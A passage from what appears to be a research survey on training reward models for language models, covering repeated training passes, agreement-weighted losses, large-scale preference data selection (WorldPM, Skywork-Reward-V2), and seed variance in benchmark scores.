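| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork mix | 0.000003 | 65.6, 66.7, 66.1 | 82.6, 93.7, 88.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu mix | 0.000003 | 63.4, 63.7, 62.2 | 63.2, 76.0, 74.5 | −3.7 |

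A second pass raised the average in four of the five setups, and a third never improved on the second. Malik and colleagues therefore dropped the three-pass option from their later experiments. For eight of their 18 combinations of base model and data, the best model had two passes.

Focus improved from one pass to three in every setup, even at the highest learning rate, where everything else got much worse. Kaufmann and colleagues found the same on MultiPref. They write that the gains from the third pass are concentrated in Focus, though they plot the category scores without giving the numbers. Their explanation is that further training teaches the model to notice off-topic answers, which helps on the benchmark, but also makes it overfit to other patterns in the training pairs.

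The third pass raised the RewardBench 2 score by an average of 3.4 points across the ten data sizes. Focus makes up a sixth of the score, so it would have to rise by about 20 points to account for the whole gain. At the full data size, where the third pass added only 1.5 points, Focus would have to rise by 9 (own calculations). Rises of this size are plausible, so a benchmark average can go up even when a reward model is mostly getting better in one category.

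Other developers avoid repeating data. *Command A* (2025), a technical report by the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward model performance on a second pass over the same data. Cohere's peak learning rate was 0.00004, twice the highest rate in the table. Within the table, the average fell with every extra pass only at the highest rate. The learning rate may explain why Cohere and Malik's team reached different conclusions, but this is only a guess, because the right rate also depends on the batch size and the model. With little extra work, a developer can check whether more passes help by saving a checkpoint after each pass and testing it on held-out pairs as well as on a benchmark.

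### Learning more from each pair

Kaufmann and colleagues also kept the pairs and the number of passes fixed and changed what the model learned from each pair. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, each a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. From these they computed an agreement score:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{(c_+ - c_-) + 0.5\,(s_+ - s_-)}{4}$$

Here $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the numbers of clear preferences for the chosen and the rejected answer, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the numbers of slight ones. Three clear preferences for the chosen answer and one slight preference for the rejected answer give (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. Two slight preferences for the chosen answer and two ties give 0.25.

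The training method sorts small groups of comparisons by agreement, usually four or five at a time, and pushes the reward model to give larger margins to those with more agreement. For two comparisons, it maximizes

$$P = \frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

where $d_1$ is the reward margin for the comparison with more agreement and $d_2$ the margin for the other. The 1 in each denominator represents a margin of zero, so the formula also rewards the model for putting the chosen answer ahead. With only one comparison, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

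If the two margins are 2.0 and 0.5, *P* is 0.46 when the larger margin belongs to the comparison with more agreement and 0.14 when it belongs to the other. The Bradley-Terry probabilities multiply to 0.55 in both cases, so the standard loss is the same (own calculation).

With the full training set, this method scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 52.6 for the standard loss. With 70% of the data it scored 53.1, still slightly above the standard loss's score on the full set. The improvement was mainly in Safety, Ties and Math. But at the smallest training size, the method scored 30.0, about three points below the standard loss, and it only matched it at 20% of the data.

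The gain seems to come from the agreement scores themselves. When Kaufmann and colleagues ordered comparisons randomly, in groups of two, the score fell to 47.7, well below the standard loss. Ordering them by how long annotators took gave 47.2. Ordering them by whether a single annotator called the preference clear or slight gave 53.2, which is not significantly better than the standard loss. Using the agreement scores as target probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss added only about half a point, which could also be chance.

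The agreement method matched the standard recipe's score with 30% fewer pairs, but it used four labels per pair instead of one, so it needed about 2.8 times as many labels (0.7 × 4, own calculation). The method makes sense for a dataset that already has several labels per pair. For a developer who pays for each label, one label on each of many more pairs might have worked better, but Kaufmann and colleagues couldn't test this because MultiPref has too few comparisons.

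### Smaller samples and combined datasets

Malik and colleagues report that training on only part of the Tulu mix or the Skywork mix, both far larger than MultiPref, lowered performance. This suggests that more pairs of the same kind can still help well beyond 10,000, contrary to the flat curves from 2024. But they don't give figures or the sizes of the subsets. If they kept the number of passes fixed, the models trained on less data also received fewer updates, and the result has the same ambiguity as the MultiPref curve.

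They give full results for combining the two mixes. The table shows the best RewardBench 2 average for each base model.

| Base model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both | Gain over the better mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 2.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 8.8 |

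The combination scored highest with every base model. Qwen gained 8.8 points, much more than the others, but 5.3 of those points came from the small Ties domain (own calculation). A gain of 2 or 3 points is a better estimate of what the combination adds.

Longer training probably doesn't explain this gain. For Tulu 8B SFT at a learning rate of 0.000003, one pass over both mixes (about 350,000 pairs) scored 67.9. Three passes over the Skywork mix (240,000 pairs counting repeats) scored 66.1, which was lower than the score after two. Three passes over the Tulu mix (810,000 pairs counting repeats) scored 61.9, even though that run was more than twice as long as the combined one. However, the combined run's lead of 1.8 points over the Skywork mix is small for single runs.

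But the two mixes contain different kinds of data, so the gain from combining them is evidence more for variety than for quantity. Variety doesn't always help either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that pooling almost all the popular open preference datasets produced a worse reward model than using its own curated mixture of millions of pairs.

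## What do millions of pairs add, and how much does selection matter?

The experiments described so far used at most a few hundred thousand pairs from any one source. In 2025, two teams used millions. A team at Alibaba trained on 15 million barely filtered pairs made from forum votes, and some abilities kept improving to the end. The Skywork team collected 40 million pairs and found that raw pairs added almost nothing, while the pairs it selected produced large gains.

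### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took their pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, they drew two answers with different net votes and labeled the one with the higher net vote as chosen. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the pairs and tested them during training.

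Their main curves show the Bradley-Terry loss on existing benchmarks, not accuracy. They sorted the tests into three groups:

- Adversarial tests have a rejected answer that looks good but contains a planted error or misses the request. Loss fell as a power law, meaning by a constant percentage with each doubling of the data, at all three model sizes.
- Objective tests have answers that are verifiably right or wrong. The largest model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, such as graduate-level science questions. The smallest improved on none.
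- Subjective tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, or judgments by GPT-4. Loss soon leveled off or rose, whatever the model's size.

Points further along a curve have had more weight updates as well as more pairs, so, as in the MultiPref experiment, it is unclear which made the difference. In a side experiment that helps separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 256 updates with batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, or 640,000 to 10.2 million pairs in total (own calculation). Bigger batches always did better, so more pairs helped at a fixed number of updates, though possibly only because a bigger batch makes each update more precise.

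In the largest model's run, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences, but they report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the drop would happen again.

### Why did the subjective tests stay flat?

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains this result. People and AI judges often prefer long, formatted answers, and the reward model relied less on length as training went on. Early in training, it correctly ranked 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising. A reward model that relies less on length will lose points on a test whose labels favor longer answers.

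To test this, they added style to the prediction:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta_1 Z_1 + \beta_2 Z_2 + \beta_3 Z_3 + \beta_4 Z_4$$

*D* is the difference in reward between the two answers, and the *Z* terms are their differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The weights are the ones that best fit the test labels, so *R* measures how well the reward model predicts preferences once style is accounted for.

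Correcting for style made a big difference for the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 judgments, and the difference grew with model size and training. After the correction, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 judgments. Style therefore explains much of why bigger models had looked no better, but not why more pairs didn't help, because the corrected curves still didn't improve with more data. The correction also barely changed the results on the trained annotators' ratings, where the loss was flat too. Wang and colleagues leave open why more data didn't help.

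Overconfidence is another possible cause, but the curves stayed flat even though the weight *α* rescales the margins to fit the test, which removes most of the effect of overconfidence. Without this rescaling, if a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a model that ranks every pair correctly has an average loss of 0.56 when its margins are all 1.1 and 0.80 when they are all 3 (own calculation).

A simpler explanation is that forum voters and chatbot users want partly different things. The Skywork team trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4 on PPE's human preference pairs, the highest of all. Wang and colleagues' model, trained on 800,000 forum pairs, scored 62.8. The training recipes differ, but the gap is large for this test. The Arena model scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, which penalizes models for favoring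 style, while most of the models trained on large mixtures scored above 70. The right pairs can therefore raise subjective scores, but part of what the model learns from them is probably the voters' preference for style.

### What the votes did for accuracy

Wang and colleagues plot accuracy during training but report few exact values. The reward model reached about 90% accuracy on two adversarial tests. Its accuracy on some safety tests fell late in training, perhaps because it became too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous.

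They do give accuracy for smaller training sets, all with the 7-billion-parameter model. The "filtered" sets contain only pairs for which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model's ranking matched the votes. They modified some of the tests, so these figures are not comparable with published scores.

| Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE correctness | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
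| Quora, 800,000 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Reddit, 800,000 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| StackExchange, 800,000 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| StackExchange, 2 million | 85.9 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 84.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 64.1 | 63.5 |

Choosing the forum was, in effect, the most important selection Wang and colleagues made. With the number of pairs fixed, using StackExchange instead of Quora raised the RewardBench score by 15 points. Going from 800,000 to 2 million StackExchange pairs added an average of 0.7 points over the five tests, or about half a point per doubling (own calculation). Filtering raised Quora to the level of StackExchange but did little for StackExchange, which has stricter moderation.

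They also tested whether training on the 15 million forum pairs first improves later training on a conventional preference dataset. They describe the three datasets as human preferences, but the labels in UltraFeedback come from a language model. The table shows the average score across 18 benchmark parts, corrected for style, without and with the forum training (own calculation).

| Dataset for the final training | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
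|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 75.8 → 78.5 | 78.0 → 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 76.7 → 77.8 | 79.6 → 81.0 |
| RLHFlow mixture, 800,000 pairs | 78.6 → 79.9 | 82.0 → 82.3 |

Training on forum pairs and then on 7,000 human-labeled pairs worked almost as well as training on 800,000 pairs from the mixture alone. With the full mixture, the forum pairs added little, especially for the larger model. The paper's headline gains of more than 5% are relative, so a rise from 57.7 to 61.0 on one test counts as 5.7%. In a separate comparison using the largest model, the first 5 million forum pairs gave much of the benefit.

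### How the Skywork team selected 26 million pairs

The 40 million pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* come from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of them contain prompts or answers written by language models. The team began with its own earlier set of 80,000 pairs and a larger pool of unchecked ones. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge this particular case. The selection then went through eight rounds of four steps:

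1. Annotators checked a small number of pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final judgment themselves.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and kept the checkpoint that agreed best with the human labels.
3. For each human-labeled pair, a search program fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right answer. At a probability of 0.6 it fetched four, and at 0.9 only one.
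4. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their verdicts.

The first stage produced roughly a million pairs. The second stage used no human labor. The team trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. It then kept each of the remaining tens of millions of pairs if the original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

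Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That makes roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the 26 million selected pairs (own calculation).

### Raw pairs against selected pairs

The team compared raw and selected data using an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. The table shows the average benchmark score as the pairs accumulated over the eight rounds. For the third column of figures, the team also added discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. For the last column, a reward model and language models selected the pairs without human-labeled examples.

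| Stage | Raw | Selected | Selected plus swapped | Selected without human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

The selected sets produced better reward models than the raw sets, despite being smaller. The gap widened in the second stage, when another 12 million raw pairs left the reward model no better than the one trained on the seed set, while selected pairs brought their largest gains.

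The last column suggests that the human labels matter a great deal, although they make up a tiny share of the data. It may even understate their value, because the reward model used for filtering there seems to have come from the main process, which used human labels. In the first round, selection by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while selection by people raised it by 2.3.

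The gain also depended on what information and tools the annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. With the notes on each pair, the gain was 1.1 points, and with search engines and other tools it was 3.2. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and scores from these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points even before relabeling. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is probably real.

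### Turning discarded pairs around

The final collection excluded 14 million pairs. The experimental model described earlier, which has the highest published RewardBench 2 score, was trained on the 26 million selected pairs plus swapped pairs from the excluded pool. It averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the swapped pairs. Some of that gain may come simply from having more pairs.

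Swapping labels works only if the filter is accurate. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the team's two reward models had kept and 92% of the labels the models had swapped. When the two reward models from 2024 were the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%, so many of the swaps would have introduced new errors.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with forum votes. When they trained on pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the voters, RewardBench scores fell to between 16 and 20, far below chance. With the labels swapped, those scores would be equivalent to 80 to 84, close to the 84 to 86 from the pairs that filtering would have kept. But they concluded the opposite, that the disagreements reflect genuine human preferences and that filtering teaches a reward model to copy the filter.

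Both teams may be right about different pairs. On PPE's correctness tests, the disputed forum votes led to accuracy of 35 to 36%, so following those votes meant favoring wrong answers on questions that have a right one. No such check exists when two people like different answers. The Skywork team acknowledges that its guidelines may miss minority preferences and that it did not examine the swapped pool closely.

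### Small models against a large one

One of the Skywork models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 over the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The smaller model scored higher on five benchmarks and lower on the two RewardBenches, where it trailed by 8 points on the newer one.

The team presents this as evidence for data quality, but the small model also had far more data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, INF-ORM's training set derives from the earlier Skywork set of about 80,000 pairs. The small model, with about a fortieth of INF-ORM's parameters, therefore had more than 300 times as many pairs (own calculation).

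A preliminary 8-billion-parameter model gives better evidence that quality matters. It scored higher than INF-ORM after training on only 290,000 selected pairs, or 1.8% of the early collection. That is 3.6 times as many pairs as INF-ORM had, but the preliminary model was about a ninth of the size.

The base model also matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 and Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3. The selection may have suited Llama better. The development curves come from a Llama 8B model, and if the reward models in the selection loop also used that base, the search for similar pairs would have concentrated on the mistakes Llama-based models make.

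### The first Skywork set

The argument for small, selected datasets dates to 2024, when Liu and colleagues used the older RewardBench to compare models trained on three different datasets. Those models are now outdated, but people still cite the result to support the claim that data quality matters more than quantity.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
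| Preference 378K | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork set, 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The 80,000 pairs were selected from the 378,000, while the 700,000 come largely from other sources. Most of the gain, 4.5 to 4.9 points, therefore came from changing the sources. Selecting from the 378,000 pairs added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, in what appear to be single runs. The selected set had less than a quarter of the pairs and was trained with fewer updates, so the discarded pairs at least weren't needed.

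The selection rules were rather improvised. Liu and colleagues used another reward model to score the synthetic Magpie pairs, which made up about 93% of the 378,000, and kept the top 30% in math and in code and the top 10% of the rest. That model rated answers from a small language model too highly, so they lowered those scores by hand. Of the safety pairs, they kept only difficult ones that an earlier version of their own reward model already ranked correctly, because adding all of them had hurt its general performance.

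The advantage over the 700,000 pairs also depends on the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes results for a reward model trained on those pairs and for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data in 2024, although the recipes may differ. The 2024 model leads by 7.5 points on RewardBench and 7.8 on RewardBench 2, but trails by an average of 2.5 points on the other five benchmarks (own calculation). Liu and colleagues raised their scores to 95.5 and 96.8 by filtering the data further after the release, but wrote that this might be overfitting to the benchmark.

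### Does quantity or selection drive accuracy?

None of these experiments varies quantity and selection separately.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, up to 15 million pairs | Pairs and updates | Source, learning rate after warm-up |
| WorldPM, three forums | Source | Number of pairs, base model |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, raw or selected | Selection and number of pairs | Pool of candidates |
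| First Skywork set, 378,000 or 80,000 | Selection, number of pairs and updates | Sources, base model |

No team reports repeated runs for these results. Gaps of 7 to 15 points are too large to be chance, but gaps of about a point, such as the one between training on 378,000 pairs and training on 80,000, may be chance.

Selection could also have favored the benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team removed pairs that shared long runs of words with benchmark prompts, which guards against copied questions but not against tuning to the benchmarks. It compared its methods by their benchmark scores, and it advises others to watch those scores when deciding when to stop buying data. The seed set had been built to do well on RewardBench. GPT-4o was one of the labelers, and the related model GPT-4 supplied the labels in RMB.

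The language models that labeled the data average 86.0 on the seven benchmarks when they vote together, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. Much of what the reward model learned may be their judgment. But it scored well on very different kinds of benchmarks, and it agreed with people on 81.2% of a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Tuning to one benchmark wouldn't produce these results, although the team that trained the reward model also built the private test.

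The raw curve is flat, but random labeling errors only slow learning, so 12 million extra pairs should still have brought some improvement. The errors in the raw pool are therefore probably systematic. If many labelers share a bias toward a certain format, adding more of their labels reinforces it. The Skywork team noticed something similar in early, unpublished tests, where mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on features such as text format. The pool of public datasets mentioned earlier also averaged half a point less than the best single dataset in it.

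On this reading, extra pairs help only if they are well selected, and the gain then depends on how many there are. The Skywork results fit this. As the data grew from the 290,000 selected pairs that were enough to match INF-ORM to the final 26 million, the average score over six benchmarks rose by at most 13 points, or 2 points per doubling (own calculation). That is a high estimate of the effect of quantity, because the labeling also improved. The forum votes fit too, since StackExchange's 15 million pairs came from one fairly consistent community.

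### Work since 2025

No experiment from 2026 appears to have repeated either test with millions of labeled pairs. The controlled study by Aouad and colleagues stopped at 300,000, and other recent projects used fewer. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained its 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 pairs. *RightDiff* (2026) started from a pool of about 109,000, most of it the old Skywork set, and used 55,000 to train a generative judge. The last 5,000 were pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. This is nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' rule for safety data, which kept only pairs the model already ranked correctly.

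Generative judges may need especially few pairs. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes criteria for each comparison and another applies them. The model that applies them improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes this to explicit criteria making the task much easier to learn. Another likely reason is that the judge starts from a language model that can already compare answers.

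Other researchers look for large datasets that, like the forum votes, need no labelers. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut web documents in two and treated the real continuation as chosen and a mismatched one as rejected. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text steadily raised scores on both RewardBenches for base models of several families and sizes. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, and its models with 4 and 8 billion parameters beat some older models with 70 billion. The paper leaves larger training runs to future work, so it is not yet clear whether such data would keep helping at the scale of the forum votes.

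## How much does a score change when the same training is repeated?

Many of the results so far come from single training runs, and repeating a run with a different seed would give a somewhat different score. Researchers call this variation seed variance and usually report it as a standard deviation. On held-out pairs from the training source, the standard deviation is typically a few tenths of a point. On RewardBench 2, it was 2.7 points across 30 runs of one recipe, but those runs differed in more than the seed.

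### What the seed changes

A reward model starts from a trained language model, so runs initially differ only in the random weights of the new head. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gave each reward model its own random head and then trained the whole network. The head's weights affect every early update to the layers below, so two runs with different heads end up with different weights throughout.

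The seed also fixes the order of the training pairs. If the recipe uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each update, the seed determines which parts. Kaufmann and colleagues did not use dropout in their 30 runs.

Fixing only one of these sources of randomness may not help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, five for each condition, and measured how much the final loss varied. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the two variances added up, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105 (own calculation). Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but the result fits earlier findings that a slight disturbance is enough to cause most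 of the variation.

A reward model's score can change even when training is repeated with the same seed. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same three seeds and the same listed settings for both. They tested the models on 22,561 held-out pairs.

| Seed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
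| 7 | 74.32% | 74.33% |
| 17 | 74.88% | 74.74% |
| 29 | 74.55% | 74.90% |

Two runs with one seed gave almost the same accuracy, but runs with another seed differed by 0.35 points. A likely cause is that graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training magnifies the differences. The runs could also have differed in a setting that wasn't listed.

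### Why runs agree on familiar pairs but not on unfamiliar ones

If the better answer in the training pairs is usually both more specific and longer, one training run may learn to rely mostly on specificity and another mostly on length. Both reward models will do well on held-out pairs from the same source, where the two features go together, but the second will do much worse on a benchmark with long, vague wrong answers. Researchers call this underspecification because the training data doesn't determine which of several solutions a run will find.

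Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with language models that are now old and small. They pretrained five T5 models, differing only in seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times, for 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out pairs about summaries and helpful replies, the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

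The reward models disagreed much more when choosing among new answers from a language model. With 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. For comparison, two random picks would differ 94% of the time (own calculation). Some of the disagreement may be between answers that are about equally good. But near-ties don't explain all of it, because reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answers significantly lower than reward models from the same pretraining run did. Larger models showed this gap too.

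Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between the reward models. As a language model was trained to score higher on one reward model, its answers moved further from the training data, and the reward models ranked them less consistently. The effect was strongest when training allowed the language model to change a lot.

Most developers start from a single published language model, so they never see the variation from pretraining. Repeating only the fine-tuning therefore understates how much a reward model could have varied, but it is still the right test for comparing two recipes that start from the same language model.

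### How large are the measured spreads?

The table shows standard deviations for reward models trained with a standard recipe. We calculated the value for Lin and colleagues from their first set of runs.

| Source | Test | What changed between runs | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Held-out pairs | Seed | 3 | 0.3 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Held-out pairs | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 25 per task and size | 0.3 to 0.8 |
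| Kaufmann and colleagues | MultiPref test | Seed, training pairs, labels and test pairs | 30 | 1.4 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | RewardBench | Seed, training pairs and labels | 30 | 2.3 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Seed, training pairs and labels | 30 | 2.7 |

The figures from Kaufmann and colleagues are for the full training set. With less data, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 rose to as much as 5.4 points.

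Malik and colleagues also list a few runs repeated with the same settings. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and another scored 72.9 and 71.9. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, two differences this small would occur only about 5% of the time (own calculation). Their scores therefore probably vary less between seeds, but two comparisons are too few to show how much less.

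Standard deviations estimated from a few runs are imprecise. With three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between half and six times the measured value. Lin and colleagues' low figure is more believable because the three seeds were also within about 0.5 points of each other for each of the other four training objectives they tested. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.7 points over 30 runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.6 (own calculations).

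### Why are the spreads so different?

Scores vary more between runs on smaller tests. Each run gets some borderline items right and others wrong, and these differences average out better over thousands of items than over a hundred. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured this with ten ordinary language models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on a test with about 10,000 questions and 2.2 points on one with 100.

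RewardBench 2 is more exposed to this than its 1,865 prompts suggest, because half of the final score comes from three domains with only 102 to 183 prompts each. Suppose that in every domain, chance decides three prompts in ten by a separate coin flip in each run. The standard deviation of a domain score with *n* prompts is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

For the six-domain average, this assumption gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so two runs would typically differ by about 0.9 points, which is close to the differences Malik and colleagues saw between repeated runs. On 22,561 pairs, it gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points (own calculation), close to what Lin and colleagues found. The share of three in ten is a guess, but it fits both results reasonably well.

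Independent random variation on each prompt can't explain the 2.7 points, however. Even if chance alone decided the result on every prompt in RewardBench 2, the standard deviation would be at most 1.4 points (own calculation). Results on many prompts must therefore have changed together in Kaufmann and colleagues' runs, as they would if the model had learned a general skill in some runs but not in others.

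The results for shorter training support this explanation. After two passes over the full training set, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 5.5 points, twice that after three passes. The team drew the pairs and labels the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from the length of training. The third pass mainly improved Focus, so perhaps some runs had already learned to spot off-topic answers after two passes and others caught up during the third. A standard deviation of 16 points in Focus alone would produce one of 2.7 points in the average (own calculation), but Kaufmann and colleagues don't report the spread for each domain.

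Their runs were also short, with roughly 270 updates for the full training set, while Lin and colleagues made 3,123 updates on about 100,000 pairs. When scores are still rising steeply, a run that is slightly ahead can have a much higher score. In the MultiPref experiment, the spread in scores shrank as the training set grew and the curve flattened.

Some of the spread must come from changes in the data, because each run used a different split and a fresh choice of labels. The smallest training sets contained labels from only about 23 of the 227 annotators on average (own calculation), so a few unusual annotators could have had a large influence. The team didn't repeat runs on fixed data, so we don't know how much of the 2.7 points comes from the seed alone.

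Much of the spread on MultiPref's own test probably comes from the choice of test pairs rather than from the reward models. Drawing about 1,500 new test pairs for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. That leaves about 0.9 points for the seed and the training data combined (own calculation), which is not far above the other two teams' results on familiar pairs.

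A developer with hundreds of thousands of training pairs should therefore probably expect a standard deviation closer to 1 point than to 3 on RewardBench 2. This is an informed guess, because no team appears to have published dozens of repeated runs at that scale.

### Ten reward models that share a network

Rewards can differ widely in ways that accuracy doesn't show. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan had ten reward models score the answers in the older RewardBench from 1 to 20. They calculated the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the ten rewards for each chosen answer, and of the ten differences in reward between each chosen answer and the rejected one.

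| Category | Mean variance of the chosen answer's reward | Mean variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points on the 20-point scale, so the ten reward models often gave the same answer quite different rewards. But much of this disagreement doesn't affect the ranking, because an offset shared by both answers cancels out when their rewards are compared. If the errors on the two answers were independent, the variance of the difference between their rewards would be about twice that of a single reward. It was much smaller in every category, and close to zero in Reasoning.

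The table doesn't show how often the ten reward models ranked a pair differently, because that also depends on the size of the margins. A standard deviation of 0.3 in the difference changes few rankings if the average margin is 3, but it can reverse many if the margin is 0.1. The low variance in Reasoning could therefore mean that the reward models all strongly preferred the same answers, or that they all saw little difference between the answers.

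The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shared almost all their weights, although Banerjee and colleagues describe them as independently trained. The team first trained one reward model based on Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 pairs. It then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten heads. Each head has 2,048 weights, so this last stage changed 20,480 of the network's roughly two billion weights.

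All ten heads take the same hidden state as input, so if the shared network had not encoded a factual error, no head could have detected it. In this respect, the experiment understates how much separately trained reward models would disagree.

In another respect, it may overstate the disagreement. With a frozen network, the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima where different heads could get stuck, so longer training should bring their rankings closer together. Some of the remaining disagreement may be left over from the random starting weights. These weights also explain the shared offsets. Any part of the hidden state that is the same for both answers cancels out in the difference, so the loss never corrects the random weights that apply to it.

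Some developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust a high reward less when the members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. But agreement did not guarantee a correct judgment, since changing the seed can't remove an error that every run learns from the same data. In one case, all the members gave a high reward to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

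### What happens when only the best run counts?

A team that trains five checkpoints and publishes the best score will usually report a higher score than the recipe's average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.1 points when the standard deviation is 2.7 points. The table shows the expected gain for other numbers of runs (own calculation).

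| Runs | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | If the standard deviation is 0.7 | If it is 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.4 points | 5.5 points |

The gain from picking the best of several runs grows slowly with the number of runs, but it is already substantial with two or three. Kaufmann and colleagues' 30 runs of the standard method averaged 52.6 on RewardBench 2, so the best of them probably scored about 58. Their better method, which uses agreement among annotators, averaged 55.6. Someone who compared the best standard run with an average run of the better method would have wrongly concluded that the standard method was better.

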